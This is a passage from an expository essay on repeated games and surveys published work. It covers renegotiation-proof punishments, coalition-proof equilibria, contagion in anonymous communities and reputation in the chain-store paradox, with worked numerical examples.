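1. **A must not want to defect in the first place.** Defecting gains T − R = 2 now and loses R − S = 3 in the next round, so deterrence requires 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3.
2. **A must accept the penance.** By defecting in the penance round, A would get 1 instead of 0, but would then have to do the penance in the next round and get 0 instead of 3. Accepting is better if 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3.
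3. **B must be willing to punish.** Defecting gives B 5 instead of 3 in that round, and B's choice does not affect what happens next. B is therefore willing at any discount factor.

At the start of the penance, with δ = 0.9, B expects 32 if it goes ahead and 30 if B forgives A immediately. A expects 27 if it goes ahead and 30 if forgiven. A would like to cancel the punishment, but B would refuse. Since no course of play under the rule is worse for both players than another, the rule is weakly renegotiation-proof.

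In 1983, Farrell conjectured that constant mutual defection was the only outcome of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that could survive renegotiation. Van Damme (1986), in the working-paper version of the article mentioned above, disproved this by showing that, if players are patient enough, an equilibrium in which the punisher always profits can sustain any outcome that gives both players more than their minmax payoffs. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, accepted the correction and added that cooperation in this game is renegotiation-proof for exactly the same discount factors as it is subgame perfect.

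With the standard payoffs, that means any δ of at least 0.5, although the one-round penance needs at least 2/3. A two-round penance covers much of the range between them. It deters defection when 3(δ + δ²) ≥ 2, which is true above about 0.46. But it is harder to accept, because refusing gains 1 immediately and loses 3 two rounds later, when cooperation would have resumed. Acceptance therefore requires 3δ² ≥ 1, or δ of at least about 0.58. A third round would raise that figure to about 0.69, so lengthening the penance further doesn't help. For the remaining values of δ, players need a more complicated schedule of who cooperates when.

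Penance also works well when players make mistakes. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022), in *It's Payback Time*, studied the one-round version under the name Payback. Payback resembles tit-for-tat, except that players keep track of who deviated first, so the offender does not retaliate against the punishment. One mistake therefore leads to one round of penance instead of endless retaliation.

Bigoni and colleagues compared the rules in a game where cooperating gives the other player four times what the cooperator gives up, each move has a 12.5% chance of going wrong, and the chance of another round is 87.5%. Without mistakes, two players would get 48 each over the whole game. With mistakes, they each get 38.8 under Payback, 30.6 under tit-for-tat and 19.6 under the grim trigger. Payback does better partly because one player still gains while the other is punished, whereas mutual defection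 hurts both.

Some people seem to play this way. Bigoni and colleagues reanalysed a 2012 experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, who had attributed part of their subjects' behaviour to tit-for-tat. When Bigoni and colleagues added Payback to the candidate strategies, they estimated that 7% to 17% of subjects used it, depending on the version of the game, and tit-for-tat's estimated share fell to zero in four of the six versions. These shares are uncertain because the two strategies often prescribe the same moves. They also don't show that victims would turn down an offer to renegotiate.

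### Games where punishing does not pay

The Prisoner's Dilemma is unusually favourable to this solution because the punisher can earn 5, more than the 3 from cooperating. Farrell and Maskin derived a general condition for patient players. For each player who might deviate, some pair of actions must hold that player below their agreed payoff, however well they respond, while giving the other player at least as much as the agreement does. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found an error in the proof and gave a correct one under slightly stricter conditions in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*. The penance example does not depend on that proof, because the three conditions above can be checked directly.

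Farrell and Maskin applied their condition to two firms that collude to earn the monopoly profit. Sufficiently patient firms could sustain any division that gave each of them something if they could not renegotiate, but renegotiation rules out very unequal divisions. Each firm must get more than one ninth of the profit if they compete by choosing how much to produce, and nearly a third if they compete by setting prices. Punishing is harder in price competition because the offender can slightly undercut any fixed price the punisher charges. The punisher therefore has to randomise its price to earn a profit while keeping the offender's profit low.

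In some games, renegotiation rules out cooperation. Farrell and Maskin's example is a version of stone, scissors, paper in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they tie. Choosing at random gives each player an average of 1/3. Taking turns to win would give each 1/2, and patient players could enforce this if they couldn't renegotiate. But whatever the punisher does, the offender can respond in a way that earns at least as much as the punisher. Any punishment that hurts the offender therefore hurts the punisher too, so both want to cancel it, and only the equilibrium of the single-round game survives renegotiation.

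Many real punishments fall between these cases. *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov, 2025) describes a cartel that responds to price cutting with a price war. The war hurts every member, so they may agree to end it too soon. In a model developed with Bruno Strulovici, Safronov assumes that the firms choose the shortest price war that still makes efficient cooperation possible. A firm will be deterred only if it has enough profit to lose, so each firm needs a larger share of the profit when the war is shorter. The war can be shortened only until these minimum shares add up to the whole profit. Renegotiation therefore shortens the punishment but does not remove it. Safronov notes that renegotiation has "no bite" in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where players do not need an inefficient punishment.

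### Whether players can start afresh

The objection assumes that the players can talk after a deviation and would believe an agreement to start again. Either assumption can fail. Members of an illegal cartel may risk prosecution each time they meet, and a deviator cannot persuade the victim to forgive without contacting them. Ray describes players who talk once at the start and then "turn off all conversation", which leaves the original threat in force. Where players can communicate but negotiating lowers their payoffs, they will cancel a punishment only if it would lower their payoffs more. The grim trigger is especially vulnerable to cancellation because it destroys so much value. At δ = 0.9, each player would gain 20 by cancelling it, but only 3.8 by cancelling two rounds of mutual defection.

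Players may also doubt that a fresh start would be permanent. Farrell and Maskin assume that once the players agree on a new plan, the old one no longer binds them. According to their survey of related work, De Marzo in 1988 and Asheim in 1989 instead treated the original rule as a social norm that any player could later invoke. In Asheim's version, this can make forgiveness too risky. Suppose A defects, then proposes that B overlook it and cooperate. If B agrees, A can defect again and insist on returning to the original rule. That rule required a punishment that neither player was carrying out, and it does not penalise deviations that both make at once. B therefore has no remedy for the second defection, and will reject the proposal if B foresees this.

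*Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* adds negotiation to the game by letting players make actual proposals. It shows that later play can penalise a player who proposes to abandon a punishment and reward the one who refuses. Players may then never make such an offer, even if it would benefit both of them. This answers the objection only if the players expect the norm against such offers to hold after someone makes one, which is much the same question as whether they would uphold the original punishment. Miller and Watson's 2013 theory centres on what players do when such talks end in disagreement.

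Theorists also disagree about what makes a rule renegotiation-proof. The weak test compares only the courses of play within one rule, so permanent defection passes even when a better rule also passes. A rule fails Farrell and Maskin's *strong* test if any of its courses of play is worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. The penance rule passes the strong test when players are patient, because no other outcome would make both of them better off at any stage. But in some games, including the price-setting one with patient firms, no equilibrium passes it.

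Bernheim and Ray relaxed the strong requirement so that some set of equilibria always qualifies. For some payoffs and intermediate discount factors, their version allows only cyclic behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 1987, Pearce instead allowed punishments that hurt both players. Players keep such a punishment unless they could switch to another credible set of equilibria in which even the worst outcome is better for both. As players become very patient, the loss from renegotiation disappears. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) adopted a criterion for bargaining games that is neither stronger nor weaker than Farrell and Maskin's two.

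These disagreements matter most for rules that punish everyone, because whether such a rule survives depends on which definition one accepts. Farrell and Maskin were not convinced that their definitions were appropriate for three or more players, although their results extend mathematically to that case. A few members of a larger group might make a separate agreement and stop taking part in a punishment, which could then fail even if the whole group would never vote to cancel it.

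## When one deviator is followed by others

The rules examined so far deal with a player who deviates once and then returns to the rule. A *persistent* deviator keeps deviating. Between two players this changes little, because the victim can keep punishing. In a larger group, persistent deviation also changes what the other players gain by obeying, and some of them may start deviating too.

### The thermostat with a one-time deviator

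The hundred prisoners in the LessWrong dialogue are a convenient example because the arithmetic is simple. Under the rule, every prisoner sets their dial to 99, or to 100 if anyone went lower than required in the previous round. This applies even when the previous round was itself a punishment round. If prisoner A deviates once, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's dial | 30 | 100 | 99 |
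| Everyone else's dial | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Temperature | 98.31 | 100 | 99 |

The extra degree in round 2 deters A from deviating in round 1 to gain 0.69 degrees if the discount factor δ is at least 0.69. A prisoner who set 30 instead of 100 in round 2 would cool the room to 99.3, a gain of 0.7, but round 3 would then be at 100 instead of 99. The prisoner therefore has no reason to deviate from the punishment if δ is at least 0.7. Only these two situations can arise under the rule, so by the one-shot deviation principle the rule is subgame perfect for prisoners with a δ of 0.7 or more.

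The rule is subgame perfect when the punishment lasts one round, because the room returns to 99 if everyone carries it out. Some readers of the dialogue thought that the rule could not be subgame perfect because nobody would want to carry out the punishment. They would be right if the punishment lasted forever. The group would then have nothing worse than 100 to threaten, so any prisoner could cool the room to 99.3 without further punishment.

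### The deviator who does not stop

Suppose that A's dial stays at 30 whatever happens. Every round then contains a violation, so the rule prescribes 100 in every round after the first, and the temperature settles at 99.3. Prisoner B can keep obeying, which leaves the temperature at 99.3, or also set 30, which lowers it to 98.6. Joining A doesn't make later rounds any worse for B, because A's violation already triggers punishment in the next round. A third deviator lowers the temperature to 97.9, and with m persistent deviators it is 100 − 0.7m. Each prisoner therefore gains 0.7 by joining, however many have already joined. If they all see this, they all set their dials to 30.

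Once the others have punished A as the rule requires, they have no reason to keep cooperating, because the punishment falls on everyone and can deter deviations only while it is not in force.

If no one joins A, A lives at 99.3 instead of 99 and loses 0.3 a round. The 0.69 A gained at the start outweighs two rounds of this loss but not three. If one other player follows, A instead gains 0.4 a round. So deviating first is worthwhile only if someone is likely to follow soon, and following is worthwhile only if the first deviator is likely to continue.

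How likely? Suppose B has just seen A's deviation and thinks that A will deviate again this round with probability p. If B sets 30, B gains 0.7 now. If A has in fact gone back to obeying, B's disobedience causes an extra punishment round, which costs δ. B should join when

0.7 > δ(1 − p), or p > 1 − 0.7/δ.

At δ = 0.9, B should join if the chance p that A persists is above 22%. For an extremely patient B, the threshold is still only 30%. Below the threshold, B should obey, and the rule survives A's deviation. Whether the same deviation ends the rule can therefore depend on how likely the other players think A is to persist. Subgame perfection assumes that p is zero after every deviation, so B should always obey.

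The calculation is the same if someone other than A might break the rule, which makes large groups fragile. If each of the other 99 prisoners has an independent 0.4% chance of disobeying in a given round, the chance that at least one will is about 33%, which is enough to make obeying a mistake for any prisoner, however patient.

Milder rules are harder to bring down, because the move to 100 is then a bigger punishment.

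| Rule | One-time gain from setting 30 | Cost next round | Persistent deviators needed to beat the rule | Chance of another deviation above which an onlooker joins (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.69 | 1 | 2 | 22% |
| 98 | 0.68 | 2 | 3 | 61% |
| 90 | 0.60 | 10 | 15 | 92% |

Under a rule of 98, two persistent deviators would live at 98.6, which is worse than before they rebelled. They would be better off only if a third joined them. The number of deviators needed therefore affects whether anyone would start. But an onlooker who is sure that the first deviator will never stop gains 0.7 by joining, whatever the rule.

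### Whether the equilibrium means anything

Many readers of the dialogue could not see why anyone would punish a prisoner for cooling the room. The formal answer is that each prisoner punishes because the others would punish him if he didn't. Several readers found this unsatisfying, with some reason, since all the prisoners want the same thing and should be able to agree on 30 if they can talk at all. One reader concluded that any nastiness in such a game is an artefact of the analysis. Another asked how the prisoners could have arrived at the rule, and could imagine only that a tyrant had imposed it or that the place had once been freezing, when a high setting would have helped.

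The defenders replied that people do get stuck in arrangements that nearly all of them would like to leave. One mentioned honour killings, which some parents commit partly because they expect punishment if they refuse. On this view, a rule that two rebels can end differs only in degree from one that would take thousands. That seems right, but the number of rebels needed matters a good deal for prediction, and a rule of 99 is about as weak as such a rule can be.

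Another objection was that the equilibrium is only weak. Until somebody deviates, a prisoner who always sets 99 and never punishes does exactly as well as one who follows the rule, so the payoffs give no one a reason to stay willing to punish.

One reader ran a small simulation in which agents used one of four strategies: always set 30, always set 100, follow the rule, or choose at random. At each step an agent kept its strategy with probability 7/8 and otherwise chose again, favouring strategies that had earned more. In all ten runs, every agent ended up at 30 within 10,000 steps. But the agents started with randomly assigned strategies, so roughly a quarter of them would have been setting 30 from the beginning, and the rule would have required permanent punishment from the outset. The simulation suggests that such learners would not come to follow the rule, but it does not test whether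 a group already following it would abandon it. Another reader asked about this, and the first reader replied with the code but no result.

In this game the collapse is welcome because the rule hurts everyone, but the same reasoning can destroy an arrangement that everyone likes. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, describes a group of bargainers who get 2 each if they all stay at the table. If anyone leaves, the leavers get 1 and those who stay get 0. No one gains by leaving first, whether alone or with others. But once one person has left for good, everyone who remains does better by leaving too.

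### Rules that withstand groups

In 1959 the economist Robert Aumann proposed a more demanding test than Nash equilibrium. In a *strong Nash equilibrium*, no group of players can all benefit by changing their strategies together while the rest keep to theirs. The rule of 99 fails this test because two players can gain by deviating together, even for a single round. If both set 30, the room is 1.38 degrees cooler in that round and 1 degree hotter in the next.

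The test is so strict that many games have no strong Nash equilibrium. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation fails because either player can gain by defecting alone, and mutual defection fails because both players gain if they switch to cooperation together. But their agreement to cooperate would not hold, since each would then defect. In 1987 Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston proposed a milder test that counts only those group deviations that are themselves safe from further deviations of the same kind within the group. An equilibrium that passes this test is *coalition-proof*, and mutual defection passes. The rule of 99 would still fail, because if two players deviated permanently, either one would be worse off returning to the rule, going from 98.6 to 99.3.

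An equilibrium can also be graded by the size of the group it withstands. Halpern calls it *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k players gains by deviating. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) defines *strong* k-resilience to also rule out deviations in which one member gains while the others lose. The two coincide in the thermostat game, where everybody feels the same temperature. For patient prisoners, a rule of 99 withstands only single deviators, while a rule of 98 also withstands pairs.

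Resilience concerns what the deviators gain, so it gives no protection against someone who deviates at a loss. The bargaining table is k-resilient for every k, but one person who leaves irrationally or by mistake still ruins it. Halpern therefore adds a second property, *t-immunity*, which holds if no group of up to t deviators, whatever their motives, can make the others worse off. The bargaining table is not even 1-immune, and neither is the rule of 99, since a lone rebel raises the temperature for the rest from 99 to 99.3. Not every game has an equilibrium that is both resilient and immune, although a trusted mediator can sometimes make one possible.

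These definitions mostly treat the game as a single choice of strategy. Ali and Liu (2019), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, analyze repeated play directly. In their *perfect coalitional equilibrium*, no coalition can gain at any point by deviating together for one round, given what the rule prescribes afterwards. Coalition members can agree on what to do now but cannot bind themselves for later rounds. When all players have the same interests, only the best outcome can be a perfect coalitional equilibrium outcome. To prove this for the thermostat, let W be the hottest long-run average that any such equilibrium allows. If all hundred prisoners set 30 for one round, the worst that could follow is W again. They would therefore gain by deviating unless W is at most (1 − δ)30 + δW, which means that W is at most 30.

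This result supports the readers who expected the prisoners to escape, but it assumes that the prisoners can coordinate. *On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional Equilibrium* (Ali and Liu, 2026) connects the result to an older idea of Joseph Greenberg's, which in 1989 had already selected the efficient outcome in one such game.

When interests differ even slightly, the conclusion almost reverses. Ali and Liu proved that if no two players have equivalent preferences, nearly every outcome that sufficiently patient players can protect against deviating individuals can also withstand deviating groups. The players choose one member of each possible coalition as a scapegoat. If the coalition deviates, the others punish only the scapegoat, as though that person had acted alone. The scapegoat foresees this and refuses to take part, so the coalition never forms.

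Their example has three people and a room for two. The numbers show what each person gets per month from each arrangement.

| | Ann | Bella | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bella share | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bella and Carol share | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ann and Carol share | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol would both gain at first by moving in together. Under the scapegoat rule, Ann and Carol would then share from the next month on, leaving Bella with a payoff of 1 a month. Bella would gain 1 for one month and lose 1 in every later month, so she refuses if δ is at least one half. Carol would gain overall, but she can't make the move without Bella.

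The grim trigger, which hurts both players equally, fails this test as well as renegotiation. A rule that singles out one player for punishment holds up better, unless the coalition can compensate that player. Ali and Liu found that public payments don't help a coalition much, because the punishment can depend on who paid whom, but secret payments do help and sharply limit what the rule can enforce.

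### Contagion among strangers

Defection can also spread without any agreement, even when players don't know who started it. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) studies communities whose members change partners. In one version, players meet at random each round to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, cannot recognise one another, and see only what happens in their own matches. A victim therefore can't single out the defector for retaliation. But everyone can follow a *contagion strategy*, in which a player cooperates until they meet a defection and then defects against everybody forever.

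A single defection then spreads through the community. The defector and the victim both defect in the next round, usually against two new people, who defect in the round after that. In a community of 100, about half the members are defecting after six rounds and nearly all after nine. This prospect deters a patient player from defecting first, because others will eventually defect against that player too.

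Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, explains why it is hard to get victims of a defection to defect against their later partners. A victim in the first round knows that hardly anyone else has met a defection yet. In a community of 100, her next partner is still a cooperator with probability 98/99. If she cooperates, she gives up the gain from cheating that partner but slows the collapse of cooperation. Kandori could make her defect only by assuming that a player who cooperates with a defector suffers a large enough loss, and the loss required becomes implausibly large as the community grows. Even where the strategy works, one defection ends all cooperation.

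Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, removed much of this fragility with an amnesty. At the end of each round, everyone sees a random public signal, which has a fixed probability of triggering a return to cooperation by all players. If that probability is 10%, an outbreak lasts ten rounds on average. A shorter outbreak still deters patient players and gives victims less to gain from slowing it. Ellison showed that, whatever the payoffs, some amnesty probability meets both requirements if the players are patient enough.

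His proof, like the thermostat case, depends on the fact that each additional defector makes less difference than the one before. A player who is willing to defect when only one other person does is therefore at least as willing when many do.

The players can do without a public signal by dividing the rounds among several separate games. For example, rounds 1, 11 and 21 might belong to one game and rounds 2, 12 and 22 to another. A defection in one game then has no effect on the others. According to Pei, with the amnesty, cooperation continues almost all the time even if players occasionally defect by mistake. Without the amnesty, mistakes eventually destroy cooperation, but so slowly that patient players lose little if mistakes are rare.

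All of this applies to defectors who would rather cooperate once the trouble is over. An amnesty does not help against a player who always defects, because that player starts a new outbreak at once. Members who suspect that there are several such players may not return to cooperation at all. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) quotes Ellison's own remark that with one "crazy" permanent defector, "contagious strategies would not support cooperation".

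Sugaya and Wolitzky proved a stronger result for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners in an anonymous community. If each member has some small, independent chance of being a permanent defector, cooperation becomes impossible as the community grows, however patient the rest are. This is because an ordinary player who always defects looks like one more permanent defector. If the community contains 100 permanent defectors on average, one more changes the probability that their total falls in any given range by at most about 4 percentage points, which is too small for the others to base much of a response on. An ordinary player who always defects therefore does nearly as well as the permanent defectors, who do better than cooperators, so in equilibrium almost everyone defects.

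A large group can protect cooperation if it can hurt defectors more than it hurts everyone else. In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023), cooperation survives when players recognise their partners, because they can cooperate with one another and defect only against known defectors. Voluntary contributions to a public good can survive if the group can fine those who don't contribute, but not if it can only reward contributors, since someone who neither contributes nor pays rewards always does better than average. A reader of the thermostat dialogue applied the same point to the bad rule, which would be much harder to escape if the prisoners could hurt one particular rebel a lot with little harm to themselves.

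### What a partner's record can do

Targeting requires information about who did what. Public records are one source, and *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) examines which kinds of record are good enough. In its model, patient players from a very large population meet at random, and each sees a small sample of their partner's past actions. A few players are committed to fixed strategies.

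With the standard payoffs, players can't sustain cooperation just by looking at a partner's past actions and refusing to cooperate with known defectors. Defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Players therefore have less to gain from defecting against a partner with a bad record, who is likely to defect, than against one with a clean record. Cooperation would require the opposite incentive, so the only stable outcome is that everyone defects. Heller and Mohlin proved this for strategies that depend only on the partner's record. If players may also use their own history or the date, the result rules out only full cooperation.

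If a player who cooperates with a defector gets −5 instead of 0, defecting gains 6 against a defector but still only 2 against a cooperator, so players have more reason to defect against partners with bad records. When players see at least two of a partner's past actions, they can sustain cooperation in essentially one way. Everyone cooperates after seeing no defections, some players defect after seeing exactly one, and everyone defects after seeing two or more.

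That partial tolerance stops defections from spreading. If each player samples two actions, each defection turns up in two later samples on average. If everyone defected after seeing just one, it would cause two more, those would cause four, and cooperation would collapse. In an example of Heller and Mohlin's that fits these payoffs, the committed players choose by tossing a coin, and one sixth of the ordinary players defect after seeing a single defection. An isolated defection by an ordinary player then causes only a third of a further defection on average. The ordinary players account for about as many defections in total as the few committed ones.

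More information about earlier matches does not necessarily help. Suppose players learn whether a match ended in conflict but not who was to blame. A defection then marks the victim's record as well as the culprit's. With the standard payoffs, a defector gains 2 and loses 3 each time a later partner defects in response, so deterrence requires two thirds of a retaliation on average. The victim attracts as much retaliation as the culprit, so each defection causes an average of four thirds further defections, and cooperation unravels. Cooperation can last only if the gain from defecting is less than half of what the cooperative partner loses. Heller and Mohlin found the same limit when players can see both sides' actions in full.

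| What a player sees of the partner's past matches | Standard payoffs | −5 for cooperating with a defector |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's actions | Cooperation fails | Cooperation can last |
| Whether there was a conflict | Cooperation fails | Cooperation can last |
| Both players' actions | Cooperation fails | Cooperation can last |
| The partner's actions against cooperators only | Cooperation can last | Cooperation can last |

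The record in the last row works in every Prisoner's Dilemma. It leaves out what the partner did to defectors, so a player who punishes someone with a bad record keeps a clean one. Kandori's article contains a similar device, in which a player gets a bad label only by defecting against someone with a good one. But Heller and Mohlin regard their version as mainly of theoretical interest. They think the records people actually have show either conflicts or full accounts of past matches, and with the standard payoffs neither kind can keep a defection from spreading.

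## What one concession reveals, and how credible a commitment must be

Repeated demands let players learn what kind of opponent they face. If a target announces that it will never yield, a threatener must decide whether to test that claim.

### When a refusal is worth testing

Some targets are *committed types*, who refuse every demand whatever the consequences. Others say they will refuse but might yield. Let μ be the probability the threatener assigns to this target being committed. A threatener who makes a demand gains g if the target yields and loses c if the target refuses, perhaps because the threatener must then carry out a threat that also harms itself.

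Suppose that an uncommitted target yields at once and for good, and that a threatener who meets a refusal gives up. A test then gains g/(1 − δ) with probability 1 − μ and loses c with probability μ. It pays when

(1 − μ)g/(1 − δ) > μc, or μ < g/(g + c(1 − δ)).

With g = 1 and c = 4, a threatener who will meet the target only once should test if μ is below 0.20. The threshold rises to 0.71 at δ = 0.9 and to 0.96 at δ = 0.99. A very patient threatener may therefore test a target that is almost certainly committed, because it risks 4 once for a chance of gaining 1 in every round. (For a would-be defector patience works the other way, since a smaller chance of punishment is enough to deter a patient one.)

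These high thresholds depend on both parts of the assumption. If the target yielded once and then went back to refusing, the threatener could gain only 1 from a test, and the threshold would be 0.20 at every discount factor. The threshold also falls if an uncommitted target holds out for a while. Suppose the threatener knows that such a target refuses a certain number of times and then yields for good. The threatener then loses 4 on each refusal before the income begins.

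| Refusals before an uncommitted target yields | Test if μ is below (δ = 0.9) | Test if μ is below (δ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 3 | Never | 0.84 |
| 10 | Never | 0.55 |

At δ = 0.9, three expected refusals deter even a threatener who is certain that the target is uncommitted, but at δ = 0.99 it takes 23.

An uncommitted target might hold out that long if it expected the demands to stop afterward. Suppose it loses 2 each time it yields and 4 each time it refuses, as in the earlier threat game. At δ = 0.9, it loses a total of 20 by yielding forever, but only 18.7 by refusing six times and then being left in peace. A patient target therefore has good reason not to yield at once, and the threatener should take this into account. But whether refusing stops the demands depends on what the threatener concludes from each refusal.

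### The chain-store paradox

Selten (1974) posed the problem in *The Chain Store Paradox*. A monopolist has shops in several towns and faces one potential competitor in each, one after another. Each competitor sees what happened in the earlier towns and decides whether to enter. If it enters, the monopolist either starts a price war or acquiesces and shares the market. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) use these payoffs, where a is greater than 1 and b is between 0 and 1.

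| What happens | Entrant | Monopolist |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | a |
| Entrant enters, monopolist acquiesces | b | 0 |
| Entrant enters, monopolist fights | b − 1 | −1 |

Entering is like making a demand, acquiescing is like yielding, and fighting is like a refusal that hurts both sides. An entrant gains b if the incumbent acquiesces and loses 1 − b if it fights, so b = 0.2 gives the same ratio of gain to loss as g = 1 and c = 4.

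The monopolist cannot frighten off later entrants by fighting the first few. In the last town it has nobody left to frighten, so it does not fight, and the entrant enters. Fighting in the second-to-last town therefore cannot deter anyone, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. So every entrant enters and the monopolist never fights, just as players never cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round.

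Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out the strange implication that even an entrant who had watched the monopolist fight every earlier competitor would be certain that it would not fight now. Selten wrote of a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game-theoretic reasoning, and thought explaining it would require a theory of limited rationality.

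### How a small doubt deters

The two 1982 articles kept the players rational but made the entrants slightly unsure about the monopolist. In Kreps and Wilson's version, the monopolist has a small probability μ of being a committed type who prefers fighting to acquiescing. An uncommitted monopolist can then gain by imitating a committed one.

With one entrant left, an uncommitted monopolist acquiesces. The entrant expects b − μ from entering, so it stays out if μ is above b.

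With two entrants left, an uncommitted monopolist has a reason to fight the first, because the last will stay out if it believes strongly enough that the monopolist is committed. If μ is above b, the uncommitted monopolist always fights. If μ is below b, it can't always fight, because a fight would then reveal nothing and the last entrant would come in anyway. It also can't always acquiesce, because a fight would then prove commitment, and the monopolist would gain more from keeping the last entrant out than it would lose by fighting. So it fights just often enough that, after a fight, the last entrant puts the probability of commitment at exactly b. By Bayes' rule, the total probability of a fight, from either type, must then be μ/b. The first entrant stays out if this is above b, which means if μ is above b².

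The same argument applies at each earlier stage, and every additional round multiplies the threshold by b. With n rounds left, the monopolist deters entry if μ is above bⁿ. For b = 0.2 and five rounds, the threshold is 0.00032, so a one-in-a-thousand suspicion is more than enough. In Kreps and Wilson's example, where b is one half, the same suspicion deters entry while more than ten rounds remain.

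The monopolist is willing to fight because doing so protects its future profits. Suppose there are 100 entrants, b = 0.2, a = 2, and entrants initially see a one in a thousand chance that the monopolist is committed to fighting. In equilibrium the first 96 entrants stay out, which is worth 192 to an uncommitted monopolist. If the first entrant came in by mistake, fighting would cost the monopolist 1 and preserve 190, while acquiescing would leave it with nothing.

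Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that deterrence can work even when every entrant knows that the monopolist is not committed to fighting, but is not sure that the other entrants know it. The monopolist may then fight one entrant to protect its reputation among the others, and each entrant fears being the one it fights.

Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result from a different kind of doubt, in which entrants suspect that the incumbent may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. As these suspicions shrink towards zero, so does the probability of a price war, but the chance of deterring entry does not. A threat may therefore be working even if it is never carried out.

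In their model, a reputation can also become too expensive to maintain if some entrants have such poor alternatives that they would enter even if they were sure of a fight. Suppose that a monopoly in one town is worth 1 and that a single fight convinces everyone that the incumbent will fight. At δ = 0.9, the incumbent would pay up to 9 per fight for a reputation that deterred every later entrant. If a fifth of the entrants came anyway, it would have to keep fighting them, and would pay at most about 2.6 per fight.

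### What a concession gives away

In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, one concession permanently ends the monopolist's reputation. Committed types never concede, so entrants take any concession as proof that the monopolist is uncommitted, and they ignore any fighting it does later. Selten's reasoning then applies to the remaining towns, and every entrant comes in. This is the strongest form of the argument's fourth premise, that withholding one punishment destroys the threat.

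The prospect of this loss also stops the monopolist from conceding while many rounds remain. It concedes only near the end, when little income depends on its reputation. So the model predicts that players with a lot to lose won't concede, not that strong reputations will collapse after a single concession.

The complete collapse is partly a modelling choice. Since nobody concedes early in equilibrium, Bayes' rule does not determine what entrants should believe if somebody does. Kreps and Wilson note that the equilibrium requires only that conceding cost the monopolist at least as much as the fight it avoided. When b is one half, entrants' estimate of the probability that the monopolist is committed only has to fall from 0.10 to just below 0.0625.

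If committed players sometimes slip, a concession is evidence, but not proof, that a player is uncommitted. Suppose that committed targets yield by mistake to 5% of demands and uncommitted ones yield to 50%, and that a threatener is 90% sure the target is committed. One concession lowers that confidence to 47%. Each later refusal raises it, and it takes four to bring it back above 90%. The drop is larger if observers think a committed player would hardly ever make such a mistake. An excuse of the kind Schelling had in mind would make the drop smaller, because it makes the concession look like something a committed player might also have done.

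However, noise cannot protect a false reputation forever. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied long games in which the others see a player's actions only imperfectly. If everyone believes a player is committed, the player can lapse occasionally without much harm to that reputation, because the others will probably blame the bad signal on noise. But the lapses change how often bad signals appear, so the others eventually learn that the player is not committed. The reputation can still be valuable for a long time first.

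Observers may also see what a player did without seeing why. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) models a long-lived defender who faces a series of potential attackers. After each encounter, the defender gets a private, usually correct signal of whether the other side attacked. Later opponents see whether the defender fought but not the signal. A defender who fights half the time might be responding to attacks or fighting at random, and only the first pattern deters attackers.

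A reputation for fighting back or refusing demands is valuable only if others can tell that the defender was responding to attacks or demands. Whether they can tell depends on how fighting affects the defender's payoff. If fighting reduces its payoff less after an attack than when there was none, onlookers can infer that it fights in response to attacks, because any other pattern with the same number of fights would reduce its payoff more. A patient defender with 95% accurate signals can then secure a payoff of 0.95, where 1 is the payoff from undisturbed peace. If fighting reduces its payoff more after an attack, a rational defender would rather fight when nobody has attacked. In an example where letting an attack pass gives a payoff of 0.4, the defender's payoff then falls to about 0.43 unless opponents already thought it quite likely to be committed.

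### When the other side can also wait

A challenger who appears only once will not take a loss to learn something useful for later. This limits how often such challengers can test a reputation. With b = 0.2, an entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 20%. If a fight follows, Bayes' rule raises the probability that entrants assign to commitment at least fivefold. If that probability starts at one in a thousand, at most four entrants can be fought before later ones expect a fight and stay out. Fudenberg and Levine proved a general version of this bound in 1989. It holds in every Nash equilibrium and for whatever other types the entrants think possible, not just for the beliefs that Kreps and Wilson chose.

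A challenger who will return in later rounds may test the monopolist now in order to gain later. Kreps and Wilson found that this alone does not change their equilibrium, which is the same whether one entrant has many opportunities or many entrants have one each. The equilibrium does change if the monopolist is also unsure about the entrant, who may be a type that profits from entering even when it has to fight. Both sides then have a reputation to protect, and neither wants to give way first. In this *war of attrition*, each uncommitted player keeps fighting as long as the other is likely enough to stop soon.

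That chance can be very small. With b = 0.2, a = 2 and 100 rounds left, the entrant loses 0.8 by fighting for another round and would gain about 20 if the monopolist gave way, so it fights on if the chance of the monopolist giving way in the next round is at least about 4%. The monopolist loses 1 a round and would gain about 200 if the entrant gave way, so it needs a chance of only about 0.5%. Two players can therefore fight for a long time even if both would rather concede than fight to the end.

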